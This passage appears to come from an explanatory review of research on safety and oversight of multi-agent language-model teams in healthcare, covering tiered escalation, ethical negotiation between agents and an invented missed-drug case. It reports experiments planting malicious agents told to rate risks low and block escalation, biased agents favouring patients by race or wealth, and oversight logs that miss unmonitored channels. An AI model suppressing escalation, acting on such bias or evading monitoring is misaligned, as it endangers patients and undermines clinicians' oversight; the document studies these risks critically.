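The triage benchmark comes closest to testing whether agents follow an ethical rule. Each question assigns a principle, such as fairness or risk aversion, and an answer counts as correct if it fits that principle. The team failed to choose the matching answer in 38% of cases. In red teaming, more than a third of its answers were still inappropriate. Even the improved system therefore falls far short of a guarantee, though newer models may do better.

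Language models also graded the answers on MedSafetyBench and in red teaming. This makes large tests practical, but the grading models may miss the same dangers that the agents miss.

### Which parts of the team matter

Kim and colleagues removed or rearranged parts of the team and measured the effect, mostly on MedSafetyBench. Removing tier 1 lowered the score most, and removing tier 3 lowered it least. However, tier 1 had three agents and tier 3 had one, so part of the difference may come from the number of agents.

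Their test of where to put the strongest models is more useful. A team with the strongest models in tier 1 and weaker ones above them did almost as well as a team with the strongest models everywhere. A team with the weakest models in tier 1 did noticeably worse. Later tiers can't correct mistakes in cases they never see, so a hospital that saves money by screening cases with a cheap model risks missing dangerous ones. If tier 1 fails to escalate 20% of dangerous cases, even a perfect tier 3 can catch at most 80% of them.

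Discussion between the agents raised the score only slightly, from 4.81 without it to 4.93 when agents could talk both within and between tiers. On the triage benchmark, the tiered team's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then fell a little with more. Majority voting levelled off at about 63%. The comparison favours the tiered team, because the researchers used the best arrangement they had found for each number of agents.

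In a sample test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team averaged 19 seconds per case, against about 4 for a single model. It also cost about six times as much, though only around a tenth of a cent. The delay could matter in an emergency department, though hardly for a repeat prescription.

The researchers also added bad agents to the team, with instructions to rate risks as low and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of bad agents rose, but they stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. The escalation rule probably helps, because a single honest agent can request a review. But a bad agent in the tier above can refuse the request, so the damage depends on which agent disobeys.

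*MedSentry* (2025), a benchmark of harmful medical prompts, compares four team structures: layers, a shared pool of information, a central coordinator, and a decentralised network. Teams that shared all their information in one pool were highly vulnerable to a malicious member. Decentralised teams were less vulnerable because their members were partly isolated and could duplicate each other's work. A hospital therefore faces a trade-off, because sharing information helps honest agents notice problems but also helps a malicious one spread them.

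### Six doctors and twenty triage cases

Because benchmarks can't show how doctors would work with such a team, Kim and colleagues gave six doctors 20 triage scenarios. In each case, the doctors made their own decision, then saw a flowchart of the agents' opinions and rated how the system had handled the case.

On its own, the team got eight of the 20 cases right, or 40%, which was worse than the doctors' average of 51.8%. After the researchers added the doctors' feedback, the team got 12 right, fixing four wrong answers without changing any correct ones to wrong. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the feedback helps, because if feedback were equally likely to help or harm, four changes would all be improvements one time in 16.

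The study also doesn't test whether doctors make better decisions with the team's help, which a hospital would want to know. It tests whether doctors improve the team's answers.

The doctors often disagreed about the system. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and values around 0 mean none:

| Question | Agreement among the doctors |
|---|---|
| Did the case need human review? | 0.61 |
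| Was the recommendation appropriate? | 0.26 |
| Did the system deal with the main safety risks? | −0.10 |

The first result is moderately encouraging for a system built around escalation. The third means that one doctor's confidence in the system's safety did not predict another's. Kim and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the small number of doctors, the broad wording of the questions and the difficulty of following a discussion among agents in a flowchart. Doctors who have trouble with the flowchart in a study will probably find it harder to follow on a busy ward.

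### Whether a rule survives discussion

The honest agents in a tiered team all have the same goal, but the two agents in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) have different values. They negotiate over who gets treatment in an overcrowded hospital. One follows an ethical framework supplied through retrieved documents. The other has either no framework or instructions to favour patients by age, gender, race, wealth or citizenship instead of medical need.

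The researchers wanted a problem that no solution could solve to the satisfaction of every ethical framework. Their example is sharing a cake between Alex, who enjoys each slice more than the last, and Eli, who doesn't like cake but wants to be included. Maximising total pleasure means giving Alex the whole cake, but helping the worst-off person requires giving Eli a piece.

In the hospital version, eight patients need a mixture of intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing and surgery. One example has only three intensive care beds and two ventilators. Each agent proposes an allocation and defends it over three rounds, then submits its own final version. The agents held 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent. The models were LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

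To score an allocation, Chaki and colleagues calculate what share of the resources each patient needs that the patient gets at least some of. Someone who needs a bed, a ventilator and nursing but gets no ventilator scores 2/3. The table gives the average score of the worst-off patient for the five frameworks in the main results:

| First agent's framework | Its allocation, unaligned opponent | Its allocation, biased opponent | Biased opponent's allocation |
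|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: maximise total benefit | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian: reduce inequality | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian: help the worst-off most | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian: give extra weight to disadvantaged people | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics: give extra weight to vulnerable people | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The first agent still followed its rule after the discussion, but less closely. Its worst-off patient did slightly worse (by 0.03 to 0.09) in every row when the opponent was biased. The biased agent's own allocations were much worse, and in the Rawlsian debates its worst-off patient got almost none of what they needed.

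Chaki and colleagues conclude that the aligned agent moderates its opponent's bias without fully converting it. This is plausible, but the table doesn't show how much the biased agent changed its position, because it leaves out that agent's proposals from before the discussion. They also claim that the two agents' joint allocation can be fairer than either agent would have reached alone, but the scores are for two separate final allocations. A hospital has only one set of beds, so someone would still have to choose between the two allocations or combine them.

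The researchers connect these limits to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't explain why the biased agent conceded so little, since that agent was instructed to be unfair.

The Rawlsian agent also protected the worst-off patient less well than the prioritarian agent did, and the utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on expected survival, compared with 5.54 for the prioritarian. Chaki and colleagues think the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarian values. A simpler explanation may be that a patient's need for nursing counts as met after one hour, even if the patient needs twenty, so any agent that spreads resources thinly does well on several scores at once.

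The survival scores also look too high. The researchers drew each patient's chance of survival at random between 0 and 1, so eight patients should score only about 4 on average even if every need was met. The scores for the worst-off patient don't depend on these chances, so they are easier to trust.

Discussion can change agents' moral judgments even if none of them is biased. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and after discussions in groups of two or three. After discussion, the models found it more acceptable to directly harm one person to benefit others. A hospital that tests each agent separately could therefore approve a team that makes decisions none of its members would have made alone.

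### A missing drug and three agents that agree

In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 21 publications from 2022 to 2025, eight of which are themselves reviews. They identify seven problems:

- compound opacity, when interactions among agents make a decision hard to understand
- errors that spread and are hard to attribute
- clinicians' growing dependence on the agents
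- weaker human oversight
- risks to privacy and data security
- threats to patients' autonomy and informed consent
- contextual blindness, when agents overlook a patient's individual circumstances.

An invented case shows how the first three can combine. The eighty-year-old woman who lives with the pill dispenser falls and hits her head, and an ambulance takes her to hospital. She takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more likely after a fall, but the drug appears only in a letter from another clinic.

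| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Records agent | Summarises her long file and leaves out the blood thinner |
| Pharmacist agent | Reads the summary and finds no dangerous medicine |
| Triage agent | Reads the summary, notes that she is awake and talking, and rates the risk as low |
| Coordinating agent | Tells the doctor that the other three agents found no reason to keep her in |

The doctor sends her home. That night she returns with a brain haemorrhage.

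Each agent could give a reasonable-sounding explanation of its own step, but none of the explanations would include the blood thinner. An investigator could find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the original file. Xie and colleagues note that this problem, compound opacity, can arise even when people can partly understand the individual agents.

It would also be hard to say who was at fault. The records agent made the first mistake, but the same summary might have been fine for a patient with a sprained ankle. The pharmacist agent treated the summary as complete, but someone at the hospital or a software company had decided that this agent wouldn't read the original file. The doctor made the final decision. Xie and colleagues point out that the usual rules of medical liability assume investigators can trace harm to a particular person, tool or action.

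The doctor may have trusted the recommendation because several agents agreed. Suppose each of three agents misses a danger 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But if all three depend on a summary that leaves out the danger 10% of the time, they will all miss it in at least 10% of cases. The doctor sees the same agreement either way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own system, where agents built on the same model can make the same mistakes.

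Xie and colleagues argue that clinicians find such a consensus psychologically hard to challenge. They also cite Yousefi and colleagues, who found that users of confident AI agents credited the system with successes but blamed themselves for failures. The woman's doctor might therefore feel solely responsible for a mistake that began in a summary someone else's software wrote.

The case shows the other problems too. Her doctor's approval was little more than a formality, and several agents received her medical details. Nobody could have accurately explained to her why she was going home. The agents also didn't consider that she lived alone and might have nobody to notice if she got worse.

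### The proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Xie and colleagues collect many proposed remedies. Some would have helped the woman more than others:

| Proposed remedy | Likely effect in her case |
|---|---|
| Show the doctor where agents disagree | None, because they agreed |
| Require human approval for high-risk actions | Little, because the doctor already approved the discharge using the same summary |
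| Let staff add information that the agents lack | Useful if a nurse asked about blood thinners and entered the answer |
| Log what each agent received and produced | Investigators could find the mistake, but only after the harm |

The log would record each agent's role, input, output and confidence, which other agent used the output, and whether a person overruled it. It would serve the same purpose as the records Caesar keeps for a care home. It would cover only the channels the hospital monitors, so it could miss information that agents exchanged elsewhere.

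Having the pharmacist agent read the original file might have prevented the harm. The agent would no longer depend on the summary, but this would require more computing time and wider access to her data.

Another proposal is to give agents more freedom when a task is low-risk and easy to reverse. An agent could draft a letter by itself, but would need a doctor to confirm its interpretation of a scan and explicitly permit a treatment. A person would also be brought in when agents disagreed or their confidence was low. None of these signals would have appeared in the woman's case, unless the hospital treated every discharge after a head injury as high-risk. Ordinary software could easily enforce that rule, whatever the agents believed about her medicines.

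STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) describes a similar weakness in human-on-the-loop oversight, where agents work independently while people monitor them and take over difficult cases. The article compares the human supervisor to a school principal who doesn't learn of a problem until a student turns up at the office.

Xie and colleagues present the remedies as proposals and give no figures on how much harm they prevent. The studies they reviewed were too varied to compare directly, so the review also can't show how often each problem occurs. It is better evidence of experts' concerns than of patient outcomes. Some remedies also require staff training or someone to read the logs, and stronger privacy protection can slow the agents down.

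Tiered Agentic Oversight was tested on benchmark questions and 20 written scenarios, and the negotiation experiment used patients generated by a program. A clinical trial could randomly assign wards to work with or without a team of agents, then count missed emergencies, delays and deaths. It would also need to count unnecessary alerts, because a team that escalated every case would miss very few emergencies but soon exhaust the doctors. Kim and colleagues say future studies of their system should measure alert fatigue, workflow and patient outcomes, among other things.
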